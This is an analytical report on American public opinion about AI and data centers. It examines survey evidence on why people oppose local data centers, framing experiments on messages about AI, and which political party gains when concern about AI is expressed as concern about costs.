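In April, Gallup asked members of its web panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution. About one in five mentioned the quality of life nearby, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills.

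Fewer opponents mentioned AI itself. According to Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them*, 14% expressed a negative view of AI, 13% had a specific concern about it, such as misuse or privacy, and 12% worried about jobs or about AI replacing workers. People could give more than one reason, so the share of opponents who objected to AI could be anywhere from 14%, if these answers overlapped completely, to 39%, if they didn't overlap at all. Since 71% of adults were opposed, that is between 10% and 28% of all adults. The upper figure is probably too high, because some of the answers about jobs may have been complaints that data centers employ few people.

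Even 10% is many times the share who name technology as the country's most important problem. But Gallup had raised the subject and these people were explaining their position on it, so their answers are weak evidence of how readily AI comes to mind.

AI looks more influential when people are given a list of reasons that includes it. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked more than 3,200 adults how much five factors, including "AI development", had influenced their view of a local data center. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said they had considered all five. But when asked an open question, opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment".

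People also cite bills more often when a survey lists them as an option. In the Milltown Partners survey, 67% of voters cited rising energy bills as a reason to oppose data centers, while only about one in five opponents gave Gallup any economic reason. Boudreau reports that the top concern about data centers in Navigator's September survey was that they would use too much energy and raise utility costs (44%), followed by their use of scarce water (38%), less reliable electricity (29%), and secrecy and residents' lack of a say (24%). Because the top item combines energy use with utility costs, people who care only about the climate and people who care only about their bills could both choose it.

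*Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 3,424 adults in July, in which 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 38% to 60%. The survey question itself connects AI with the environment, so these results don't show how many people would make the connection unprompted. Answers to Gallup's open question suggest that many would, at least when thinking about a data center.

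### Is it the building, the party or the price?

Counting everyone who opposes data centers as worried about AI could overstate public concern about AI. Some opponents may simply dislike large buildings near their homes, high prices, or the political party that supports the industry.

Dislike of large buildings can't explain all of the opposition to data centers. In Gallup's March poll, 53% of respondents opposed building a nuclear plant in their area, 18 points fewer than opposed a data center. Opposition to a nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. The comparison isn't perfect, because a nuclear plant supplies electricity and a data center uses it.

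Most opponents also have no data center nearby, but they may still be reacting to a local dispute over one. Climate Power's *Data Center Survey Memo* (2026) found that 46% to 54% of voters in contested areas had heard a lot or some about data centers, compared with 38% of voters living near existing ones, which was about the national average. Someone whose opinion comes from a zoning dispute may have heard a lot about noise and farmland and almost nothing about AI.

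Partisanship explains some results better than others. Ramakrishnan and Sanders report that Democrats drove much of the rise in concern about AI's environmental impact. But in Pew's survey about bills, Kennedy and Kikuchi found that similar shares of both parties called data centers a major reason for higher costs, although the parties disagreed about regulation and extreme weather. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers also grew in both parties between spring and summer, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. President Trump vocally supports data centers, so these Republicans were not following his position.

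People who worry about the availability and affordability of energy are only slightly more likely to oppose a local data center. In Jones's report, 73% of them were opposed, compared with 65% of people who weren't worried. Worry about the environment predicted opposition better, with 78% of those who were worried opposed, compared with 52% of those who weren't.

### Data centers as a stand-in for AI

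Americans have become more negative about both AI and data centers, but by different amounts. The table compares Navigator's December survey, reported by Russell and colleagues, with its September survey, reported by Boudreau.

| | Dec 2025 | Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable view of AI | 49% | 42% |
| Unfavorable view of AI | 41% | 51% |
| Unfavorable view of data centers | – | 58% |
| Would oppose a data center in their community | 32% | 58% |
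| Would strongly oppose one | 17% | 36% |
| Think data centers are bad for the country | 18% | 41% |

Unfavorable views of AI rose by 10 points, while opposition to a local data center rose by 26, so growing dislike of AI is unlikely to explain the whole increase in opposition. But some of the new opponents may already have disliked AI in December, since more people disliked it then than opposed a local data center.

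The totals also don't show how many people dislike both AI and data centers. In September, 51% of Americans had an unfavorable view of AI and 58% had an unfavorable view of data centers, so the share who disliked both could be anywhere from 9% to 51%.

The best argument for reading opposition to data centers as concern about AI starts from the correlation between the two attitudes. In December, people with a favorable view of AI supported a data center in their community by 52% to 21%. The national figures imply that everyone else opposed one by about 43% to 21%. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) also found that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed. They are more pessimistic in general, but the gap was far wider on data centers, which a general tendency to complain would not explain. The firm concluded that attitudes to AI were a critical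 factor.

Timing also supports this reading. The University of Virginia notes that the public largely welcomed data centers for more than a decade, and opinion turned only when companies began building them for AI. But the new data centers are also much bigger, and people might object to their size whatever they were used for. A defender of this reading could reply that AI uses water and electricity, so a resident who complains about that use is complaining about AI, much as someone who complains about exhaust fumes is complaining about cars.

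The best evidence against this comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and reinterviewed 1,241 of them in June and July. The table shows the average change in their answers, in percentage points.

| View | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes new data centers in their area | +12.5 | +9.0 to +16.1 |
| Thinks government has done too little to regulate AI | +3.4 | −0.3 to +7.1 |
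| Expects AI's impact on the country to be negative | −1.4 | −5.1 to +2.3 |

The figure in the last row fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. It should have risen if people had turned against data centers because they had become more worried about AI. Navigator found a decline in AI's popularity, but over a longer period and with a different question, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

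In one survey, heavy AI users were also nearly as opposed to local data centers as nonusers. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet 64% of nonusers and 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center. Because the groups had only 253 and 483 people, true opposition among nonusers could be anywhere from about 6 points lower to 14 points higher than among heavy users. A 10-point gap would fit these results and would also fit a fairly strong link between disliking AI and opposing data centers.

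When University of Virginia researchers asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would win their support, the median answer was $10,000, and only 22% wanted more than $1 million. This suggests many people object to costs a company could compensate them for. But someone who fears AI might also take the money, since blocking one data center would do little to stop the technology.

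Most opponents of data centers object to their resource use, cost or effects on a neighborhood, while a minority object to AI itself. By Gallup's coding, that minority is between about one in seven and two in five opponents. Counting all opposition as concern about AI would therefore greatly overstate that concern, but counting none of it would leave out millions of people who gave AI as a reason without prompting. A careful analyst would report complaints about AI separately from complaints about data centers.

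The panel results don't rule out that people who already disliked AI in March may have learned by July that data centers run it, and turned against the buildings without changing their minds about the technology. In that case, opposition to the buildings should have grown most among people who expected AI to do harm when the center first interviewed them. If it grew just as much among those who expected AI to do good, the increase probably had more to do with the buildings themselves. The center could check this without new interviews because it has both sets of answers from the same people.

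## What do framing experiments show about which label moves opinion?

People can blame data centers for their electricity bills without wanting a law against data centers. Asking people what they blame measures that belief, but only an experiment can show whether hearing about a link between AI and another problem changes what they want done. So far, researchers have changed people's beliefs about AI more easily than their views on regulating it.

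### The design

Suppose a researcher suspects that people would regulate AI more strictly if they thought of it as a threat to jobs. She randomly assigns half her sample to read a paragraph about software replacing office workers. The other half, the control group, reads nothing. Everyone then answers the same question about a law on AI. If 58% of those who read the paragraph and 53% of the control group support the law, the paragraph's effect is 5 percentage points. When people answer on a numerical scale, the effect is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

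In equivalence framing, the researcher changes only the wording. For example, she could tell one group that a data center will use 5% of the region's electricity and another that it will leave 95% for everyone else. Both groups get the same facts, so any difference in their answers comes from the wording. Replacing "important" with "serious" in the most-important-problem question came close to equivalence framing and had no detectable effect.

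In emphasis framing, each version of a text draws attention to a different consideration, such as lost jobs or dangerous mistakes. Nearly all the experiments on AI work this way. People who change their minds after reading such a text may have learned something relevant rather than been confused by it.

### How many people it takes

An effect of 5 points would matter in a close vote, but it takes a large sample to detect one. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and want an 80% chance of finding one that is. Those standards put the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the formula for the size of each group. When support is near 50%,

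*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The experiment therefore needs about 3,140 people. A typical poll of 1,000, split in half, can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a 2-point effect would take about 19,600 people, or 9,800 per group.

Claims about parties need far larger samples. If a third of the sample is Republican, finding a 5-point effect among Republicans takes about 4,700 people per group. In the poll of 1,000, each half would include about 167 Republicans, enough to detect a difference of 15 points or more.

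Showing that a message works better on one party than on the other is harder still, because each party's effect has its own sampling error. Detecting a 5-point gap between the two effects would take about 3,140 Republicans and 3,140 Democrats in each group, or nearly 19,000 people in total, including those who are neither. When a smaller study reports that a message "worked with Democrats but not Republicans", the two effects may well be the same.

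### Changing the reason for a factory closure

Experiments on automation began before most people had used a chatbot. In Baobao Zhang's three studies, learning about automation did not change people's opinions on trade and immigration. Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) quotes her conclusion that greater awareness did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for technological disruption. Axios reported that these policies included retraining programs.

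In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) kept the job losses constant and changed the reason for them. In the summer of 2018, Americans recruited online read a news story about a garment factory with 900 workers. Six versions each gave a different reason why the factory was about to close. The control group read about the same factory's plans for the year, with no closure. Participants then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give financial assistance to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict clothing imports. The analysis covered 5,685 people, with 804 to 822 in each group.

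| Reason for the closure | Chose restricting imports | Change from control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No closure (control) | 10% | – |
| New technology | 16% | +6 |
| Lower demand | 17% | +7 |
| Bad management | 12% | +1 |
| Production moving to France | 25% | +14 |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 31% | +21 |
| Production moving to Cambodia, with a mention of labor abuses | 30% | +20 |

The changes are rounded separately, so some differ by a point from the percentages beside them.

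People care about why jobs disappear as well as how many are lost. Bad management was the only reason that clearly increased support for financial assistance, perhaps because import restrictions would also have rewarded the managers. The stories about a factory moving to France and to Cambodia differed by a single word, but support for import restrictions was 6 points higher in the Cambodia version. Moving a factory to Cambodia is a different event from moving it to France, so this isn't equivalence framing.

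The most useful result for AI is that blaming the closure on new technology made people more likely to want import restrictions, even though imports had nothing to do with it. However, Di Tella and Rodrik didn't offer the option of limiting automation, so some people may have chosen import restrictions as the closest available way to protect the jobs.

The response also depended on politics. The technology story raised support for import restrictions by 8 points among Trump supporters and had no detectable effect among Clinton supporters. That difference is uncertain because each group had only about 150 Trump supporters and 300 Clinton supporters. The partisan gap in responses to the trade stories was much larger and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

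### AI as a threat to jobs

Later studies suggest that Zhang's result depended partly on which policies she asked about. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) summarizes a 2022 experiment by Golin and Rauh in which information about automation increased support for redistribution but had little effect on people's plans to retrain. The claims clerk might want higher taxes on companies that replace their staff but not want to take a government retraining course.

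An average effect of zero can also hide large changes of opinion. If a message raises support for a policy by 6 points in half the population and lowers it by 6 points in the other half, the average effect is zero. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effects on the labor market. The information reduced their concerns, but whether they then wanted more or less from government depended on their prior beliefs.

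Zhang returned to the subject with Anil Menon, a political scientist at UC Merced. In an experiment described by UC Merced (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three forecasts that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that only the 2060 forecast, the most distant one, significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found that forecast more credible.

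That doesn't prove that distant dates are more frightening than near ones. With about 610 people per group, one forecast's effect could be statistically significant and another's not, even if the two effects were almost the same size. Comparing the 2026 and 2060 groups directly would be more informative. The experiment does give campaigners reason to doubt that announcing imminent job losses will alarm people.

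People can also change their minds about policy without becoming more worried about themselves. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 working-age adults in Britain and found that direct exposure to generative AI made people more positive about the technology and no more likely to feel at risk, but more supportive of progressive social policy. The researchers concluded that concern for society outweighed self-interest. A poll only about people's fears for their own jobs would have missed this change.

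### AI as a user of energy

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested the energy label on 2,142 Americans. One group read that AI's energy use rivals that of whole countries, another read that AI can cut energy use in buildings, and a control group read nothing. All three then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The negative text lowered the average by 29.4 points, and the positive text raised it by 20.5.

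Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies moved less than a fifth as far as beliefs about the environment. On a similar 200-point scale, the negative text raised support by 5.4 points from a control average of 41.7. The positive text lowered it by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant. This may be because most people already favored such rules, so a new reason added little.

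Even the 5.4-point result is less certain than it looks. Brodeur and colleagues reported a *p*-value of 0.027 from a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would double that to about 0.054, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. The one-sided test is legitimate because they registered their prediction in advance, but the result needs repeating.

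The negative text also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points, and less inclined to use AI themselves. Complaints about energy can therefore affect how people see AI as a whole. In the dispute over whether opposition to data centers is really opposition to AI, neither side usually considers that some people may object to the electricity use first and come to dislike AI because of it.

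### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics of AI companies argue that warnings about human extinction distract the public from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. They showed people five news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, each with a short introduction, while a control group saw no headlines.

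The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, this increase was smaller and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

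One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, the catastrophic headlines lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale (corrected *p* = 0.051). In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the estimate was a small increase that could easily be due to chance. Across all groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

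The findings are good evidence that a person can worry about both kinds of harm. They are weaker evidence about priorities, because people rated each kind separately. Someone could rate both highly and still, after reading about extinction, name it first when forced to choose. Individuals' ratings also don't show what happens in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain an open question.

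### Testing several features of a law at once

A standard framing experiment changes one thing at a time, but a law has many features. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two proposals whose features the researcher has combined at random. Here is a pair of the kind that Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
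| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops it | Technology firms | Government authorities |
| Level | National | International |

Someone might choose Proposal 1 because they want safety, because they trust technology firms or because they prefer national rules, and a single choice can't show which. Over thousands of random pairs, however, safety proposals come with each of the other features equally often. The researchers can then compare how often people choose safety proposals and innovation proposals, whatever else they contain.

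Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred government to technology firms and international rules to national ones, but those gaps were about a quarter as large.

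The 12-point gap understates how often people chose safety over innovation when the two proposals had different purposes. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so those choices couldn't favor either one. Dividing 12 by the remaining 57% gives a gap of about 21 points, or a split of roughly 60% to 40% in favor of safety.

The most relevant comparison is between workplaces, policing and warfare. The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three. People favored government over technology firms to make the rules for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between the two for the workplace. Presenting AI as a jobs issue may therefore make people less insistent that government ensure safety, without reducing their preference for it.

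Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety and preferred rules written by government to rules written by technology firms. In China the preference for safety was not statistically significant, and Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. Left-right ideology made no difference to the results across the seven countries.

The phrase "against AI harms" takes the harms for granted, which could load the question. The researchers tried to prevent this by starting each set of pairs with a text that gave benefits and risks at similar length. The experiment doesn't show how much people care, because respondents had to pick a proposal in every pair, including on matters they would never raise with a politician. People who considered AI risky preferred safety more strongly, but the researchers didn't randomly assign that belief, so persuading others of the risk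 might not have the same effect.

### Forty-one points for a power source

*Polling Memo* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) reports on interviews with 5,428 people about data centers, conducted for Climate Power in early 2026. When asked about an AI data center near their community that ran mainly on "clean energy sources like wind or solar", 53% supported it and 28% opposed it. When the energy sources were "fossil fuels like coal or natural gas", 31% supported it and 47% opposed it. Net support (support minus opposition) was +25 with clean energy and −16 with fossil fuels.

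The preference for clean energy is bipartisan, as described in the deck that Blue Rose Research prepared from this work, but its size differs greatly between the parties.

| Net support for a nearby data center | All | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy | +25 | +31 | +19 |
| Fossil fuels | −16 | −39 | +7 |
| Difference | 41 | 70 | 12 |

Changing a single phrase evidently changes whether a majority supports a data center. But a data center with wind turbines is a different project from one with a gas plant, so people who answer differently about the two are not being inconsistent. Both versions named a power source, so we can't tell how much of the 41-point gap comes from wind and solar making data centers more attractive and how much from coal and gas making them less so. Blue Rose doesn't say whether it randomly assigned each person one version. If everyone answered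 both, seeing them together could have exaggerated the contrast.

Trump voters' answers show that the power source was not the only thing that affected support. In the same deck, 50% of them did not support building data centers close to where people live. But when the question described one near their own community that ran on coal or gas, they supported it by 41% to 34%. The general question made it easy to reject all such projects, while the specific one asked people to judge a particular project. A city council that relied on either result alone could misjudge its residents.

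### An effect doesn't show what people already thought

A framing experiment shows that people can make a connection once someone has pointed it out, but it gives little evidence of how many had made it beforehand. It therefore can't establish that a successful message expressed what people already felt, though campaigners sometimes treat the message's success as proof of this.

Suppose 70% of people who blame data centers for higher bills support a limit on building them, compared with 50% of people who don't. Suppose also that people who are convinced by a message to blame data centers become as likely to support the limit as those who already did. The table shows what an experiment would find in three populations.

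| Already blame data centers | Convinced by the message | Support in control group | Support after the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% | 54% | +4 |
| 40% | 20% | 58% | 62% | +4 |
| 95% | 5% | 69% | 70% | +1 |

The message has the same effect in the first two populations, although nobody in the first had connected data centers with bills and 40% of the second had. It has little effect in the third, where almost everyone had already made the connection and few people were left to convince. Because the effect depends on how many people change their minds, an experiment could appear to fail when concern about AI is already widespread but expressed as concern about something else.

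This may help explain an odd result in Blue Rose's work. When people compared concerns about data centers two at a time, they picked higher utility costs more often than any other concern, in 64% of matchups. But among messages for candidates for governor, one about data centers raising utility bills increased support by only 0.6 points and ranked in the 30th percentile of messages tested. The top message, about keeping humans in charge of decisions on health care, job applications and legal rights, increased support by 1.9 points. Voters may have already believed the claim about bills. But the message also attacked Trump and "Big Tech billionaires", so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the bills argument.

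Researchers could interview people twice to find out whether the message reminds them of a link they had already made or suggests a new one. In the first interview, they would ask people with higher bills what caused the increase, without mentioning data centers. A few weeks later, they would run the experiment on the same people. If the message changed the views of those who had already blamed data centers, it probably worked as a reminder. If it changed only the others' views, it gave them a new idea, and the earlier polls had not missed any concern about AI among them.

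### Rival messages and fading effects

Experiments usually show people only one side of an issue, whereas campaigns expose them to several. Brodeur and colleagues tested messages about AI's environmental harms and benefits, but no participant read both, so the two might cancel out or one might have a much stronger effect. To find out, researchers would need a control group, a group for each message, and a fourth group that reads both in random order. Lundgren and Tallberg came closer to real conditions by telling all participants about benefits and risks before asking them to choose, and participants still favored safety.

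People in a town with a proposed data center may hear in the same week that it will raise bills, that it will pay for schools and that the developer is hiding something. An opponent's message about electricity might have a large effect on someone who has heard nothing but no effect on someone who has just read the developer's promise to pay for its own power.

Most experiments also measure opinion within minutes of the message. According to ScienceBlog, Menon and Zhang acknowledged that their single survey couldn't track how views might change over months of exposure to news about AI. Measuring how fast an effect fades is expensive, because researchers must find the same people again and the remaining effect is smaller. If a 5-point effect shrinks to 2 points, they need more than six times as many people to detect it. So a follow-up that finds no lasting effect may have had too few participants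 to detect one.

Events can also make a message more persuasive. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups on the dangers of AI. The script for the first round cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, and participants tended to dismiss the dangers as conjecture. Before the second round, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident and saw a "sizable persuasive effect", although most participants had not already heard of the incident. The new script may not explain the whole effect, since the two rounds involved different people at different times. Still, the result suggests that researchers should not assume a message about catastrophic risk will always do as badly as it did in earlier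 tests.

### Tests by people who want a message to work

One of those earlier tests came from advocates for AI regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three each about children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They used best-worst scaling, in which each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs ranked first and children second. Inequality was among the weaker themes, and existential risk came last.

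There was no control group, so the test ranks the 18 messages against each other but doesn't show that any of them changes minds. People may also be poor judges of what would persuade them. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. The clerk could find the message about jobs the most compelling and respond by signing up for a course instead of writing to her representative.

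Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could pull down the theme's average. This happened with mental health, where a message about an AI therapist did very poorly. Without it, the theme's average score was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as the best about as often as they picked them as the worst.

Campaigns' published results can also mislead because campaigns test many messages and publish the ones that do well, so readers can't tell how many others were tested. If a campaign tests 20 messages that have no effect, each against its own control group, each message still has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. The chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

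A campaign that publishes only significant results also exaggerates any small real effects it reports. With 500 people per group, a difference must be at least 6 points to be statistically significant. A message with a true effect of 2 points can reach that threshold only in a sample where chance makes the effect look at least three times as large as it is.

A firm can also mislead readers by how it presents an honest result. ITIF complained that Blue Rose had headlined a finding that 69% of Americans thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, while burying an almost even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%). Blue Rose's deck on data centers went further. Its question began "If AI became more intelligent than humans", but the key takeaways dropped that condition and said nearly seven in ten people believed "AI's rise will be mostly harmful for society". That summary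 would count people who like today's AI but fear a superhuman version as opponents of AI in general.

ITIF has a stake in the argument as a critic of Blue Rose's politics, and a message test isn't wrong because a campaign paid for it. Campaigns have good reason to want accurate results for their own use, even if they publish only some of them. Outsiders can trust an experiment more when the researchers have publicly listed its outcomes beforehand. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), the registration of an experiment scheduled for June 2026, lists an index of support for AI regulation among its main outcomes, along with redistribution and taxes on capital. If the eventual paper mentions only redistribution, readers will be able to tell that the regulation result is missing.

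## Which party gains when concern about AI is expressed as another issue?

When a candidate says that data centers raise electricity bills, voters may hear an argument about the cost of living, and they may already trust one party more on that. Political scientists call this advantage issue ownership. In the fall of 2026, voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans on the economy and the cost of living, but polls differed on which party they trusted more on AI. Democrats therefore stood to gain when people expressed worry about AI as worry about prices, although party loyalty limited how many votes that could change.

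### What it means to own an issue

In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996), John Petrocik argued that voters see each party as better at handling certain problems. A party earns this reputation by paying attention to a problem for years, often because its supporters care about it. Its candidates then try to make the election about that problem. For example, a candidate can win votes by getting people who already trust the party on health care to think about it when they vote, without changing anyone's opinion on it.

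Petrocik thought that ownership of some issues was temporary. When the economy does badly, voters blame the party in power, and the other party gets what he called a "lease" on the issue.

Voters can also connect a party with an issue without trusting it to handle that issue, as Stefaan Walgrave, Jonas Lefevere and Anke Tresch pointed out in *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership* (2012). For example, the insurance clerk may think of Republicans when she hears about AI, because President Trump promotes it, but still trust Democrats more to protect her job.

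Patrick Egan's *Partisan Priorities* (2013) found that parties in office prioritize the issues they own, with more spending and more laws, but don't necessarily get better results or choose policies that the public prefers. If most voters trusted Democrats on AI, that could mean they expected Democrats to act on it, but it wouldn't show which law they wanted.

| Idea | How a pollster could ask about it |
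|---|---|
| Trust (Petrocik) | "Which party would do a better job of handling AI?" |
| Association (Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch) | "Which party do you think of first when you hear about AI?" |
| Priority (Egan) | The trust question, compared with what each party's supporters want government to put first |

Pollsters mostly ask the trust question. *What Is Issue Ownership and How Should We Measure It?* tested this question with experiments in a nationally representative panel and concluded that it lacks validity and is partly redundant. A loyal Republican can answer "the Republicans" without ever having thought about AI policy.

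### A party question that follows the label

Every September since 2004, Gallup has asked people to name the most important problem and then asked them about the parties, according to Gallup's *Neither Party Dominates in Favorability or Trust*. The Miami Herald reports that people are asked which party can do "a better job of handling the problem you think is most important".

The clerk named "jobs" as the most important problem, so her answer is about which party can better handle jobs. If she says "the Democrats", she adds to their lead, but Gallup doesn't learn which party she would trust to deal with the software that threatens her job. The high school teacher would judge the parties on the cost of living, even though AI matters more to her.

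Democrats led on this question by 40% to 38% in 2025. A year later they led by 44% to 33%, according to Political Wire's *Voters Trust Democrats More Than Republicans* (2026). The question has a good record of predicting elections. Ruffini's *The election indicator that beats them all* (2026) dates its last outright miss to 1948, though Gallup says only that the party ahead on it has won most presidential elections since 1952. So few people name technology that the answers can predict who will win without measuring trust in the parties on AI.

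The party that benefits from a label can also change quickly. Gallup separately asks which party will do a better job of keeping the country prosperous. Republicans led by 53% to 39% in 2023. *Democrats Hold Big Edge On Economy* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Democrats led by 51% to 37% in 2026. Worry about AI expressed as worry about the economy would have fallen under an issue that favored Republicans in 2023 and Democrats, by the same 14-point margin, in 2026. This advantage looks more like a temporary lease, in Petrocik's terms, than lasting ownership.

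The size of the advantage also depends on the question. In July 2026, Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) found the parties almost level, at 37% to 36%, on whose economic policies people agreed with. In August, Lange and Layne reported that Democrats led by 36% to 28% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 951 registered voters on which party had the better plan or approach for the cost of living.

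### How much could a label be worth?

A September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll covered both AI and other issues, which allows a direct comparison. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported the results.

| Issue | Party with more trust | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | Democrats | 10 |
| Cost of living | Democrats | 8 |
| Economy | Democrats | 7 |
| Immigration | Democrats | 7 |
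| AI | Republicans | 2 |

Suppose 100 voters worry about AI and trust the parties in the same proportions as everyone else. Republicans lead by 2 points among them if they think of their worry as being about AI, but Democrats lead by 8 points if they think of it as being about the cost of living. Changing only the label shifts the lead by 10 points, with no change in how worried the voters are.

The gain in votes would be much smaller. If 90 of the 100 people always vote for their usual party, the label can affect only the other 10. A 10-point change in the lead among those 10 is one vote, assuming they vote on this issue alone.

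It is also doubtful that worried voters trust each party on AI as much as other voters do. "Handling AI" can mean speeding it up or restraining it, so an enthusiast may trust Republicans for the same reason that a worried voter distrusts them. Pollsters who want to know which party gains from concern about AI should report worried respondents' answers separately.

### Does AI have an owner?

Polls on the two parties and AI have produced a tie, a small Republican lead and a clear Democratic lead.

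| Poll | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Dec 2025 | 23% | 25% | 52% |
| Rothschild | Sept 2026 | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Navigator Research | Oct 2026 | 32% | 23% | 44% |

The first and last rows come from Navigator's surveys, reported by Russell and colleagues and in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). The 52% and 18% are what remained after subtracting the two parties' shares. The Rainey Center, a policy group, found voters split 38% to 37%. By contrast, Rasmussen Reports reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on a survey it began the day after the Times poll came out.

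Opinion probably didn't swing back and forth that fast. Many people have no firm view, so their answers depend on the choices a pollster gives them. In October, 44% of Americans told Navigator that they trusted neither party on AI or weren't sure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy.

The Republican share was 19 points higher in the Times poll than in Navigator's October survey, while the Democratic share was only 8 points higher. One reason may be that Navigator asked about "Trump and Republicans". In *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page summary of an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was handling his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% weren't sure. Some of these unsure Republicans may say "not sure" when a question mentions Trump and "Republicans" when it doesn't.

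In September, 19% of Americans said that Trump and congressional Republicans were focused on AI, and 13% said so of congressional Democrats, Boudreau reported. Navigator's October survey found Democrats 9 points ahead on trust, so being seen as focused on AI evidently isn't the same as being trusted on it. A voter who says the president is focused on AI may mean it as a criticism, that he should be paying attention to grocery prices instead. "Focused on" is also only a rough measure of which party people associate with AI, since neither may come to mind when they think about it.

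### Ownership or party loyalty?

In the Times poll, Democrats led by 7 to 10 points on four issues, an average of 8, but trailed by 2 on AI. The four leads are close to what we would expect if people simply named their own party whatever the issue, but the AI result is 10 points below their average. The same people answered all the questions, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large, and at least some voters judged the parties differently on AI.

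The change over time looks more like party loyalty. Between December and October, Navigator's polling on AI moved from a 2-point Republican lead to a 9-point Democratic one, a swing of 11 points. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the Democratic lead on Gallup's question about the top problem grew by 9 points, from 2 to 11. Morris (2026), in *Democrats lead by 13 points on trust to handle voters' top problems*, found similar growth in a monthly poll that asks nearly the same two questions, from 4 points in the spring of 2025 to 13 points in May 2026. Almost none of the top problems in Gallup's poll were about AI, so Democrats gained about as much trust on other subjects as on AI.

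Gallup's other results fit this explanation. Brenan's *Democrats Have Advantage on Party Image and Issues* (2026) reported that Americans also viewed the Democratic Party more favorably than the Republican Party. People who come to like a party better may start to trust it on AI without hearing about its AI policy.

In the *Trump and AI* poll, Democrats' disapproval of Trump carried over to his handling of AI much more than Republicans' approval did. Among Democrats, 95% disapproved of his performance as president and 86% disapproved of his handling of AI. Asked what they prioritized on AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% chose innovation, but more of them thought Trump prioritized innovation (42%) than safety (28%). Democrats could try to win over Republicans who want more caution, but those Republicans can be unsure about Trump and still not trust Democrats.

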